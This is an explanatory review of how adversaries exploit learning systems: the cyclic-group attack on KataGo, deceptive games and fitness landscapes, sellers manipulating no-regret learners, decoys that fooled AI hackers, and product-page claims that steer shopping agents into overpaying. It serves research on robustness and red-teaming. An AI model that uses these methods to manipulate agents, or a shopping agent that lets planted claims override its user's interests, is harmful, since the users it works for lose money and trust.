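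By a rough calculation, extra search seems to have helped KataGo much less against the adversary than it does against a normal opponent. Going from 4,096 visits to ten million doubles KataGo's search about 11 times, and the adversary's odds of winning fell from 36 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. On the Elo scale used to rate Go and chess players, where a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, KataGo gained some 460 points, or roughly 40 per doubling. According to KataGo's public training log, each doubling of speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 points in ordinary games between its networks. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the log's estimate comes from games with hundreds of visits per move, and gains usually shrink as search grows.

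In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Someone who used KataGo's confidence to decide when to double-check its play would have learned of the problem too late. The adversary's estimates of the same games changed more gradually and were less confident.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that even novices beat a version of it on KGS, an online Go server. It gained nothing from searching beyond 600 positions per move and may have got worse, so its success does not come from reading further ahead than KataGo. Simple hand-written strategies did poorly against the version of KataGo with the passing rule, which suggests that the adversary had learned something fairly sophisticated. People had been using KataGo as a training partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as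 Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

Earlier versions of KataGo provide another test of whether training removes weaknesses. The adversary that beat the final network also did well against a version about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against a still earlier and weaker one. An adversary that had learned to beat that weakest version did badly against the two later ones. Training therefore removed some of KataGo's mistakes, but the later versions had weaknesses that the weakest one did not share, at least not in a form the first adversary could use.

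### Why the network misjudges loops

To play well, KataGo's network has to predict which groups will live and which will die, usually long before any stones are captured. David Wu's explanation for its failure on loops starts from the rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones, which works for ordinary groups but not for cyclic ones. In an interview with the *All Things Go* podcast, which Go Magic published in edited form, he says the group inside the loop may be alive, or may have enough liberties to win the race against the loop around it, but the network predicts otherwise. KataGo therefore estimates that its loop is safe and doesn't defend it.

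Self-play training can leave even a mistake this serious uncorrected, because the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly rates the inner group as dead, the player who owns that group has no reason to fight for it, and the player who owns the loop has no reason to protect it. As a result, the program seldom experiences the capture that would lose it the game and let it learn from the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a program whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and get stuck.

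In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu writes that the network seems to generalize too little from other fights to get loops right, and that because loops are so rare in self-play, it fails even on some that humans find simple. He also lists ten factors that can affect a fight over a loop, such as whether there is another loop inside it. If each factor had only two possible values, there would be 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of position to learn. Wu expects any particular adversary to find one or two mistakes more or less arbitrarily and then stop exploring, because it doesn't need more.

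This account also explains why search helps so slowly, because the error remains until the search gets close enough to the capture for the network to detect it. If a program considers three moves at every turn, it needs about 4,096 positions to cover every line seven or eight moves deep, and ten million positions take it only to about 15. Real search is selective and follows some lines much further, but it spends little time on moves that the network rates as pointless. Search more easily fixes another exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, because it is only two or three moves deep.

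Wang and colleagues compared the internal signals of KataGo's network on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed a loop or left it open. The signals were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. When KataGo later trained on cyclic positions, its signals changed in much the same places. This gives some idea of where the network handles loops, but not of why it gets them wrong.

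### Whether convolution is to blame

Another possible cause is the type of network. KataGo and the other leading Go programs of the time used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring points. Wu explains in the podcast interview that information therefore needs many layers to travel across the board. A network like this might learn to judge groups by a local procedure that works for small groups but fails on large ones. According to Tseng and colleagues, Wu suggested this at one point. KataGo was not purely local, though, because Wu had added a way for a single layer to gather information from the whole board.

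To test whether convolution caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues built a program without it. They used a *vision transformer*, a network in which every point can use information from every other point within a single layer, and trained a 16-layer version entirely by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than a convolutional program with the same amount of search, but they estimate that it reached the level of the top humans at 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

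The transformer had the same weakness. The researchers trained Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary further against it, and the adversary then won 78% of its games, even though the transformer was using 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. Even that is more than expected, because an adversary that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against a program this strong. The transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11×11, so the length of some loops cannot be the whole problem.

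The test is good evidence about architecture but less so about skill, because this program was far weaker than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who had suspected that convolution caused the weakness, conceded in the discussion of "Beyond the Board" that he had probably been wrong. But because the exploit looked different against the transformer, he wondered whether the original version might have been specific to convolution. Wu replied that both versions use cyclic groups, and that which version an adversary settles on probably means little.

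In a later study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues (2025) give architecture a bigger role. They built a hybrid network, ResTNet, which for 19×19 Go mixed three transformer blocks in among seven convolutional ones. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks trained on the same million games by strong human players. The hybrid won 60.9% of its games against four older KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%. In cyclic positions, the hybrid's error in predicting who would own the stones was less than half the convolutional network's.

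Both networks then played the original cyclic adversary. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the time and the hybrid lost 23.91%. The two had learned from the same games, so the difference most likely comes from their architecture. This is a fairly direct example of a change in inductive bias reducing a known weakness.

The result is much weaker evidence about how safe the hybrid is. The 720 games came from only 24 openings, each played 30 times, and every opening already contained a loop. Games from the same opening are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the margin of about three percentage points that Ju and colleagues give. More importantly, the adversary had learned to beat KataGo and never trained against the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 2.5% of its games to an adversary that had not been adapted to it and 78% to the adapted version, even though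 the transformer was searching far more in the second case. Nobody knows how the hybrid would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

The convolutional network in this study had learned only from human games, yet it lost most of its games from these openings, so self-play cannot be the only source of the weakness. A simpler explanation that covers both kinds of training is that loops are rare in human and self-play games alike, and networks do not learn to handle them from more ordinary positions. If so, the lack of examples explains why so many different programs have trouble with loops, and the type of network affects how much trouble they have.

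### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested their cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and the predictions were often wrong. As with the transformer, even a few wins suggest that the programs share the weakness, but an attacker would have little use for such low win rates.

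Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, did far better. He studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the exploit without a computer's help. On KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the exploit against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed-source program from the Chinese company Tencent.

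Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board at the start. With that head start, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, used ordinary good play to beat KataGo two games to one, as reported by 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin received two handicap stones and still lost the first game badly. The two results involve versions of KataGo from different years, and by 2026 the program had trained on many cyclic positions. Still, the gap between the two handicaps gives a sense of how much a known weakness can help an opponent.

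The trained program probably transferred so poorly because it had learned many habits that suit KataGo in particular, while Pelrine did so well because he took away the general idea and could adjust it as he played. Finding the exploit took the equivalent of six years of work on a single processor, but a skilled person could then use it without any further computation. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop an exploit on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

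These programs were all trained in broadly the same way, and the ones with published designs used convolutional networks. Their shared weakness is therefore evidence about similar programs, but weaker evidence about systems built on different principles. Timbers and colleagues, at another laboratory, provide some independent support. They used a similar method to train an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapted. According to Wang and colleagues, this adversary won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and that results could differ in other games.

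### KataGo's 2026 networks

KataGo has changed since these experiments. It has trained partly on cyclic positions since December 2022, although Tseng and colleagues could still train new adversaries that beat it. Its architecture also changed in 2026. According to KataGo's log, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, was the first official release to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The first transformer joined the main training run, which uses computing power from volunteers, on August 25, and the run's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. According to a September 15 entry, the transformers are probably not yet as strong as they should be because of problems in training.

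AI Sensei, a service that analyzes its members' games, moved its servers to the strongest transformer within about a week of the release. The company reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but it is describing its own product and does not mention loops. KataGo's ratings do not show whether the transformer is harder to exploit either, because they come from games between KataGo networks. The project includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them was trained to beat one particular network.

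As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the new networks on cyclic groups, either on fixed positions or against a newly trained adversary. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was clearly exploitable, but it was small, comparatively weak, and had no special training on cyclic groups. Ju and colleagues' hybrid did better than a purely convolutional network, but only against an adversary that had never trained against it. The new networks are much stronger than either and have cyclic positions in their training data, so they may well evaluate most cyclic groups correctly.

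## Games and reward landscapes built to mislead a known learning method

The Go researchers had to train against KataGo's own network to find the cyclic exploit. But someone who knows only how an agent searches or learns can sometimes design a problem that defeats it. The oldest examples come from evolutionary computation, where programs search for good solutions by imitating natural selection. They keep a population of candidate solutions, discard the worst, and alter and combine the best to make new ones. In the late 1980s, researchers in this field began to design problems on which such programs would fail.

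### The trap function

A fitness landscape represents a problem by treating each possible solution as a location and its score, or *fitness*, as the height. In a *deceptive landscape*, following local improvements leads away from the best solution. Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* develops mathematical methods for analyzing how deception affects genetic algorithms, a common evolutionary method that often represents solutions as strings of zeros and ones.

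A small example is the trap function. Take strings of ten bits, and let u be the number of ones in a string. Its fitness is 10 if u = 10, and 9 − u otherwise:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 9 | 8 | 7 | … | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Steepest hill climbing compares the ten strings that differ from the current one by a single bit, moves to the best of them, and stops when none is better. From a string with five ones, which has fitness 4, removing a one gives 5 and adding a one gives 3, so the climber keeps removing ones until it reaches all zeros, where the fitness is 9 and every neighbor is worse. Only the ten strings with nine ones have the best solution as a neighbor, so the climber succeeds from 11 of the 1,024 possible starting points, counting the best solution itself. With 20 bits, it would succeed from 21 of more than a million.

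Restarting doesn't help much. A climber that restarted from a random string after each failure would need about 93 attempts on average. It would score around 60 strings per attempt, so the search would take about five times as long as guessing strings at random.

The function also misleads genetic algorithms, because they favor features that high-scoring strings share. Strings that begin with a zero have an average fitness of 4.5, and strings that begin with a one average about 3.5. Zeros also score higher on average when more bits are fixed. If nine particular bits are all zeros, the average over the two possible values of the tenth is 8.5, compared with 5 if the nine bits are all ones. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) extended the analysis to functions with two best solutions and several false ones.

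A landscape is deceptive only for particular methods. If fitness were the number of ones, the hill climber would succeed from every starting point. On the trap function, a method that always moved to the worst neighbor would soon reach a string with nine ones and find the best solution next to it. The hill climber fails there because it relies on good solutions having good neighbors, an inductive bias that helps it on most problems.

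*What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* argues that deception is only one of several independent factors that make genetic algorithms fail. A landscape that is flat except for one narrow peak, for instance, is not misleading, but it is hard to search because nothing in it points toward the peak. The trap function is still used as a test problem, and the optimization library moptipy (2026) includes it with zeros and ones exchanged.

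### Novelty search

Novelty search, one response to deceptive rewards, ignores the score and instead rewards a candidate for behaving differently from others. It measures this difference as the average distance between the candidate's behavior and the most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.

The method's inventors tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A neural network steered each robot using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and an evolutionary program improved the networks. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. The novelty version rewarded them for finishing somewhere new, and a third version selected robots at random. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder one the robots first had to pass through areas that scored much worse.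 Each version had 40 runs per maze, with these results:

| What the program rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Even in the medium maze, it always worked eventually but needed three times as many trials as novelty search.

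But novelty search also has a bias. When the researchers removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, robots could always end up somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Someone who knew that an agent sought novelty could distract it with an endless supply of useless new things.

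### Games designed against planners and learners

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, applied the idea to video games. They wrote small arcade games for a framework used in the annual General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition and ran 36 existing agents on them. Nearly all the agents were planners, which use a simulator of the game to look ahead before each move. The agents could see everything and had the correct rules, so the games misled them only through the arrangement of rewards.

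Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of trap. A greed trap offers a small reward now that rules out a larger one later. A smoothness trap hides the best solution among very bad ones, so a planner that tries a few nearby possibilities gives up on the whole area. A generality trap rewards a simple rule many times and then punishes it. Each agent played each level ten times, which makes 360 plays per level. The researchers counted a play as successful if it met a standard they had set for sensible play:

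| Level | How it misleads | Successful plays |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 (greed) | Taking the nearer coins closes off a path with more coins | 116 |
| SisterSaviour (greed) | Killing a hostage earns 2 points and a rescue earns 1, but only a player who rescues all three can defeat the enemies, worth 14 points each | 14 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 (smoothness) | The valuable exit lies beyond deadly enemies, and a poorer one is close by | 4 |
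| WaferThinMints 1 (generality) | Nine items earn a point each, and the tenth kills the player | 235 |
| WaferThinMints 2 (generality and greed) | The same, with an exit that wins the game immediately | 48 |

No agent succeeded on every level, and the best two each succeeded at least once on eight of the eleven. Anderson and colleagues conclude that someone could build a game to defeat any agent on their list.

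The games did not always mislead the agents they were designed to mislead. A simple greedy search program chose the better path in DeceptiCoins 1 all ten times. Smoothness traps should hurt genetic algorithms, yet in a second round of tests these algorithms did better than most other methods on the DeceptiZelda levels, though no method succeeded often. Anderson and colleagues suggest that three otherwise capable agents failed WaferThinMints 1 because they were generalizing about the game's objects. That may be right, but several very basic search programs failed it too, so the failures alone don't establish the cause. General knowledge of a method was enough to design games that most agents played badly, but it could only roughly predict which agents would fail which games.

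The paper also argues that more sophisticated agents are more susceptible to certain deceptions because they rely on more assumptions about typical games. Six agents that usually did very well in the official competition finished between second and fifteenth in the paper's ranking, but this is weak support because the two rankings used different scoring and all six still finished in the upper half. The three most basic search programs finished at or near the bottom, so sophistication seems to have helped overall without removing the weaknesses. *Deceptive Level Generation for Angry Birds* (2021) reports that earlier researchers defined six categories of deception for that game and found no agent that could handle them all.

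The planners in these tests did not train on the games beforehand, so Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested A2C on four of the games. A2C is a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error. The researchers trained five agents per game from different random starts and kept the algorithm's standard settings because, they wrote, "we designed the games for the algorithms."

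In the game Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first and up to 10 points once it has grown. The agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then fell as it got faster at collecting them, because they no longer had time to grow. Its final average was 229 points, while A*, a standard planner, averaged 605.

The game Invest produced the behavior in the paper's title. The player can hand points to three bankers, who later return more:

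| Banker | Points paid in | Points returned | Delay in time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 |

Over 60 time steps, investing with Red earns 8 points and investing with Green earns at most 4, but all five agents learned to use only Green. After investing, each ran to a far corner, waited for the money, and ran back, although standing next to the banker would have let it reinvest sooner. The training curve shows that agents acting at random first invested with everyone by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss of points, dropping Blue first, then Red and finally Green, and later returned to Green alone.

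Bontrager and colleagues compare this to a 1948 experiment by B. F. Skinner, in which pigeons developed odd rituals when a machine fed them at regular intervals. They also point out that the run to the corner took about as long as the banker's delay. The run may therefore have served as a clock for an agent that had no other way to track time. The strategy averaged 70 points, a higher score than five of the six planners in the comparison.

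These tests are now dated. The planners had 40 milliseconds to choose each move, and the learning agents trained for only five million frames, too few to finish learning WaferThinMints. Bontrager and colleagues thought newer versions of the algorithm might solve their games.

### Similar biases in language models

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) still uses the framework to evaluate agents based on language models. More direct evidence about greed comes from *bandit* problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and has to balance trying new options against using the best one so far. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) examines Google's 2024 Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It describes three common failures: settling too early on an option that has rewarded well, which is the failure greed traps target; repeating whichever action appears most often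 in the record so far; and working out the right action but then choosing another.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) likewise cites earlier findings that language models of the time largely failed at bandit problems. In its own experiments, however, the models were good at suggesting a short list of promising options for an ordinary bandit algorithm to test. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the results indicate which biases to look for but not how strong they are today.

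Language models are now used in evolutionary search to propose new candidates in place of random changes. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared 15 models on eight tasks, collecting 72,000 candidate solutions. The most effective models made frequent small improvements within an increasingly narrow region, and exploration was more limited than in traditional evolutionary search. Local refinement suits most problems, but on the trap function it leads away from the best solution.

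Language models can do well where simple local search has trouble. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tested several models on an artificial protein-design problem in which the effect of one mutation depends strongly on others. Every model outperformed a basic evolutionary algorithm, by between 60% and 104%. This landscape was rugged, with many small peaks, so success on it does not guarantee success on a deceptive landscape, where the general slope leads away from the best solution.

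Defenders can also build environments that mislead an AI attacker. The security company Horizon3 tested 21 models as hackers and compared them with 47 human professionals. *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* reports that the models fell for decoys, such as fake passwords, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. When models identified the trap in their written reasoning, they still attacked about 73% of the time. The figures deserve some caution because they come from a company promoting its own event, but the pattern resembles the gap between knowing and doing that researchers found in the Gemma models.

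### Playing against a learner with a known update rule

The games above show that particular agents fail, but game theorists have proved more general results about agents that keep learning while they play. In their model, a *learner* and an *optimizer* play the same game for T rounds. The learner updates its choices by a fixed rule, and the optimizer knows what kind of rule it is.

The usual standard for a good learner is low *regret*, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole game and what the learner actually earned. If r(i, t) is the payoff of action i in round t, and iₜ is the action the learner chose, then

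regret = max over i of Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(iₜ, t).

A *no-regret* learner is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Many popular no-regret algorithms are also *mean-based*, which roughly means that they play the action that would have earned the most so far. Let σ(i, t) be the total that action i would have earned up to round t of T. An algorithm is mean-based if it plays i with probability at most γ whenever σ(i, t) is more than γT below another action's total, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

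*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. For each action, it looks only at the rounds in which the learner chose that action, and asks whether a different action would have done better in those rounds. If π is a rule that replaces each action with another (or leaves it alone), then

swap regret = max over π of Σ r(π(iₜ), t) − Σ r(iₜ, t).

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare what the optimizer can earn with its *Stackelberg value*, V. This is the most it could earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy in advance, possibly a random mixture of actions, and letting the learner choose its best reply. They prove that against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can secure average earnings per round as close to V as it likes, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. Their other results concern when it can earn more.

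In their example, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's, with one small positive payoff set here to 0.01:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 points. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it cannot average more than 0 in any column. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

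Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the column with the best total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

1. In the first half, Left slowly builds up a total of 5 points, Right stays at 0 and Mid falls to −500. The learner plays Left, and the optimizer earns nothing.
2. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round and falls behind Right after about five rounds. The learner moves to Right.
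3. Mid would now pay the learner 1 point per round, but it started the second half at −500 and needs the other 500 rounds to catch up. The learner stays with Right almost to the end, and the optimizer earns 2 points each time.

The optimizer finishes with about 990 points, whereas a fixed strategy would have earned it nothing. The learner finishes with about 0. Its regret is also about 0, since no single column would have earned it more over the full 1,000 rounds. But its swap regret is about 495, because Mid would have been better in each of the roughly 495 rounds in which it played Right. The optimizer's gains come from this mistake, which ordinary regret doesn't measure.

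### Selling to a learning buyer

An earlier paper, *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), found the same weakness in auctions. A seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. In the paper's example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer half the time, 0.50 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 0.25 per round. No seller could average more than 0.50, the item's average value to the buyer.

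Suppose there are 1,200 rounds, and the buyer can bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item, free for the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 after that. A mean-based buyer keeps a separate record for each value and bids 1 as long as that bid's record is positive:

| Value of the item | Gain after 600 free rounds | Loss per round at a price of 1 | Buyer stops bidding 1 |
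|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | 0.75 | After round 800 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 0.50 | At the end |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |

The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer pays 1 whatever the value. In the remaining 400 rounds, the buyer pays only when the value is 0.50 or 1, which is half the time, so the seller earns another 200. The total is 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price.

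The seller can do better by offering more possible bids and timing the price rises carefully. Braverman and colleagues prove that against any mean-based buyer, the seller's revenue can come arbitrarily close to the item's full value, which is 600 in this example. The exploit depends on luring the buyer into bidding more than the item is worth to them. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still earn more than with a fixed price, but in general cannot capture the full value. In the same example, one auction against such a buyer earns 350.

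Anyone who understood the scheme would stop buying when the price rose, but Braverman and colleagues point out that a mean-based buyer cannot know whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly. They also cite evidence that most advertisers on Microsoft's Bing search engine bid consistently with no-regret learning. This makes the model relevant to real markets, although it does not establish that those advertisers are mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to competition between buyers.

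### Which learners are safe

Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't average more than V in the long run if the learner has no swap regret, meaning that its swap regret per round also shrinks to zero. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the optimizer's actions within each group add up to some mixture. Because the learner has no swap regret, its action in each group was close to the best reply to that mixture. V is the most the optimizer can get when the learner plays a best reply, so the optimizer can't average more than V in any group.

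The same limit applies to every no-regret learner with only two actions, because low regret then guarantees low swap regret. It also applies in zero-sum games such as Go. KataGo's defeats are consistent with this because the theorem covers learners that continue to adapt, and KataGo's weights were frozen. It therefore kept losing in the same way, and its regret kept growing.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can earn substantially more than V per round. That game may be artificial and have very many actions, so the result does not mean that such a learner is exploitable in ordinary use.

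Learners can avoid swap regret in practice, because a standard method converts a no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Braverman and colleagues built a similar algorithm for their buyer. It also avoids regret over not having acted as if the item were worth less, and it limits the seller to the revenue from the best fixed price. However, this protection can take a very long time to take effect, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). The paper adds that learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several moves per round.

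*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that in some games, an optimizer facing two no-regret learners can get less than its Stackelberg value. But *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that an optimizer can sometimes manipulate a group of learners even when each of them has no swap regret. Its motivating example is an online marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. The paper constructs algorithms that protect the whole group if every learner uses them, but these must find an equilibrium among the learners in every round, which is a hard problem. It also proves that no efficient method can work in all games unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true.

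The sellers have an easier solution if they can share random numbers that the owner cannot see, since they can then act as a single learner. Collina and colleagues note that rivals may not trust one another enough to do this, and that regulators often restrict what competitors may share. If one company supplied every seller's pricing agent, it could also provide the shared numbers, which might make this defense easier, though regulators could well object.

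### What the adversary has to know

These proofs require little knowledge of the learner. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' model needs to know only that the buyer is mean-based, not which algorithm the buyer uses. The seller can fix all the prices before the first round, and the same auction works for any probability distribution over the buyer's values. Limits on queries would therefore give no protection. Deng and colleagues' optimizer also plans its moves in advance, but it has to know the learner's payoffs and the number of rounds. Finding the most profitable plan for a given game is harder, and they left open how to compute it.

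The main assumption is that the victim keeps learning by the known rule for many rounds. Automated bidding and pricing systems may satisfy it, but an assistant built on a frozen language model generally does not. Such an assistant may adjust to what happens within a conversation, though nobody has proved that it does so in a mean-based way. Experiments are needed to find out whether these assistants follow other rules that a seller could use.

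Deceptive landscapes also occur by accident. The game Butterflies was already in the GVGAI collection, and was not designed to deceive agents, when it gave Anderson and colleagues the idea for their study. Players score by catching butterflies, and more hatch if they wait, so players who catch them all quickly lose the chance of a higher score. Agents avoided this mistake in only 158 of 360 plays. Similarly, *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) found that when language models search for better algorithms, the landscape, which nobody designed to be difficult, has many local peaks and no overall slope towards the best one.

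Anderson and colleagues suggest that methods that follow local improvement usually work because deception is limited in most naturally occurring problems. An accidental trap does harm only when it happens to come up, and it normally benefits nobody, whereas an adversary can present the trap every time and collect what the victim loses. The victim may struggle to tell a deliberate trap from an accidental one, because an ordinary introductory offer also starts cheap and becomes expensive later.

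## Whether shopping and web agents follow rules that others can use

A shopping agent reads product pages on a user's behalf, chooses something, and may pay for it. To find out which rules it follows, researchers use a method from psychology in which they change one feature of the surroundings, keep everything else the same, and measure how the agent's choices change.

### When a bias is worth exploiting

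Experiments can find large biases that nobody can exploit. If an agent picks the product on the left 70% of the time but the shop arranges its products at random, no seller gains on average. An adversary can profit only from a bias that is stable, known and easy to trigger. A stable bias keeps its direction across shoppers and model versions. A known bias is one the adversary has read about or can measure with a practical number of queries.

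Let q be a seller's chance of a sale, q′ the chance once the seller triggers the bias, m the profit per sale and c the cost of the trigger per shopper. Triggering the bias pays if

(q′ − q) × m > c.

With a profit of $20 per sale, raising the chance of a sale from 50% to 60% is worth $2 per shopper. A sentence in a product description costs far less than that. A $5 price cut with the same effect on sales would reduce the average profit per shopper from $10 (50% of $20) to $9 (60% of $15).

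An agent's preference can be strong enough for sellers to predict without harming the user. A preference for cheap, well-rated products, for example, usually serves the user.

### Claims, ratings and viewing order

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In their main test, the agent had two product pages open, both from the same category, and added one of the products to its cart. The researchers combined 50 pairs of products with ten short statements, which covered expert endorsement, popularity, scarcity, drawbacks and incentives such as free shipping. Each statement appeared on the first product's page, on the second's or on neither, which made 1,500 setups. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. In some trials, the two products had equal ratings, or equal ratings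 and prices.

On the original pairs, 14 of the 17 models were more than 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating. When ratings were equal, price usually became the main influence. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, shifted 93 points towards the cheaper product. When prices were equal too, the added statements had the most effect, shifting GPT-4o's choices by 62 points and GPT-5's by 53. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents apply simple rules in order of priority, moving to the next rule when one does not settle the choice.

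Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the original pairs. A higher rating shifted their choices by 5 points, a lower price by 9 and an added statement by 10. Only the effect of the statement was statistically significant. The agents were clearly more sensitive to ratings than people were. The evidence that they were also more sensitive to statements is weaker than the paper suggests. On the original pairs, only eight of the 17 models responded to statements more strongly than people did. Most of the effects above 50 points come from matched pairs, which the people did not see.

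Sellers can't easily use agents' strong response to ratings, since they have to either earn a better rating or fake reviews. They can use the response to price only by charging less. Statements cost sellers much less. The most effective statements were an endorsement attributed to a well-known review publication, a two-for-one offer and a popularity claim, though the two-for-one offer would cost a real seller money and benefit the buyer.

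The order in which agents viewed products strongly affected some models' choices, but the direction of the effect differed between models. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose a product it viewed first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 to 54 points less likely to do so. A seller who doesn't know which model a shopper uses could make little use of this effect, even if the seller controlled the order.

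A user's instructions can also change the rule an agent follows. In a test with six models that were given a single sentence about the user's preferences, endorsements had almost no effect if the user distrusted experts and decided almost every choice if the user valued them. A seller can therefore best predict the choices of agents whose users say little about what they want.

### What a claim is worth in money

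If statements only break ties between equally good products, they cost users little. GPT-5's results are partly consistent with this, since its response rose from 13 points on the original pairs to 53 on fully matched ones. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested the question directly by making the product with the claim more expensive. They showed models two products with the same rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised its price in steps from 0 to 26% above the other's. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses this product at a price premium of g, the claim's *price-equivalent* is

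PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

In the main test, GPT-4o always chose a headphone model with a strong popularity claim when prices were equal. The claim offset a price premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. At that premium, the seller would make as many sales as an otherwise identical rival without the claim, but earn about $17 more on each one.

How often an agent chooses a product with a given claim when prices are equal is a poor guide to how much more the seller can charge. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with a scarcity claim 95% of the time, but a 1.6% premium was enough to cancel the advantage. It chose a product described by how many buyers kept it, instead of how many returned it, 72% of the time, but still favored that product at premiums of up to 22%.

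The price-equivalents for headphones were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Strongest popularity claim | Expert endorsement | Scarcity | Positive framing of the same fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 9.3 |
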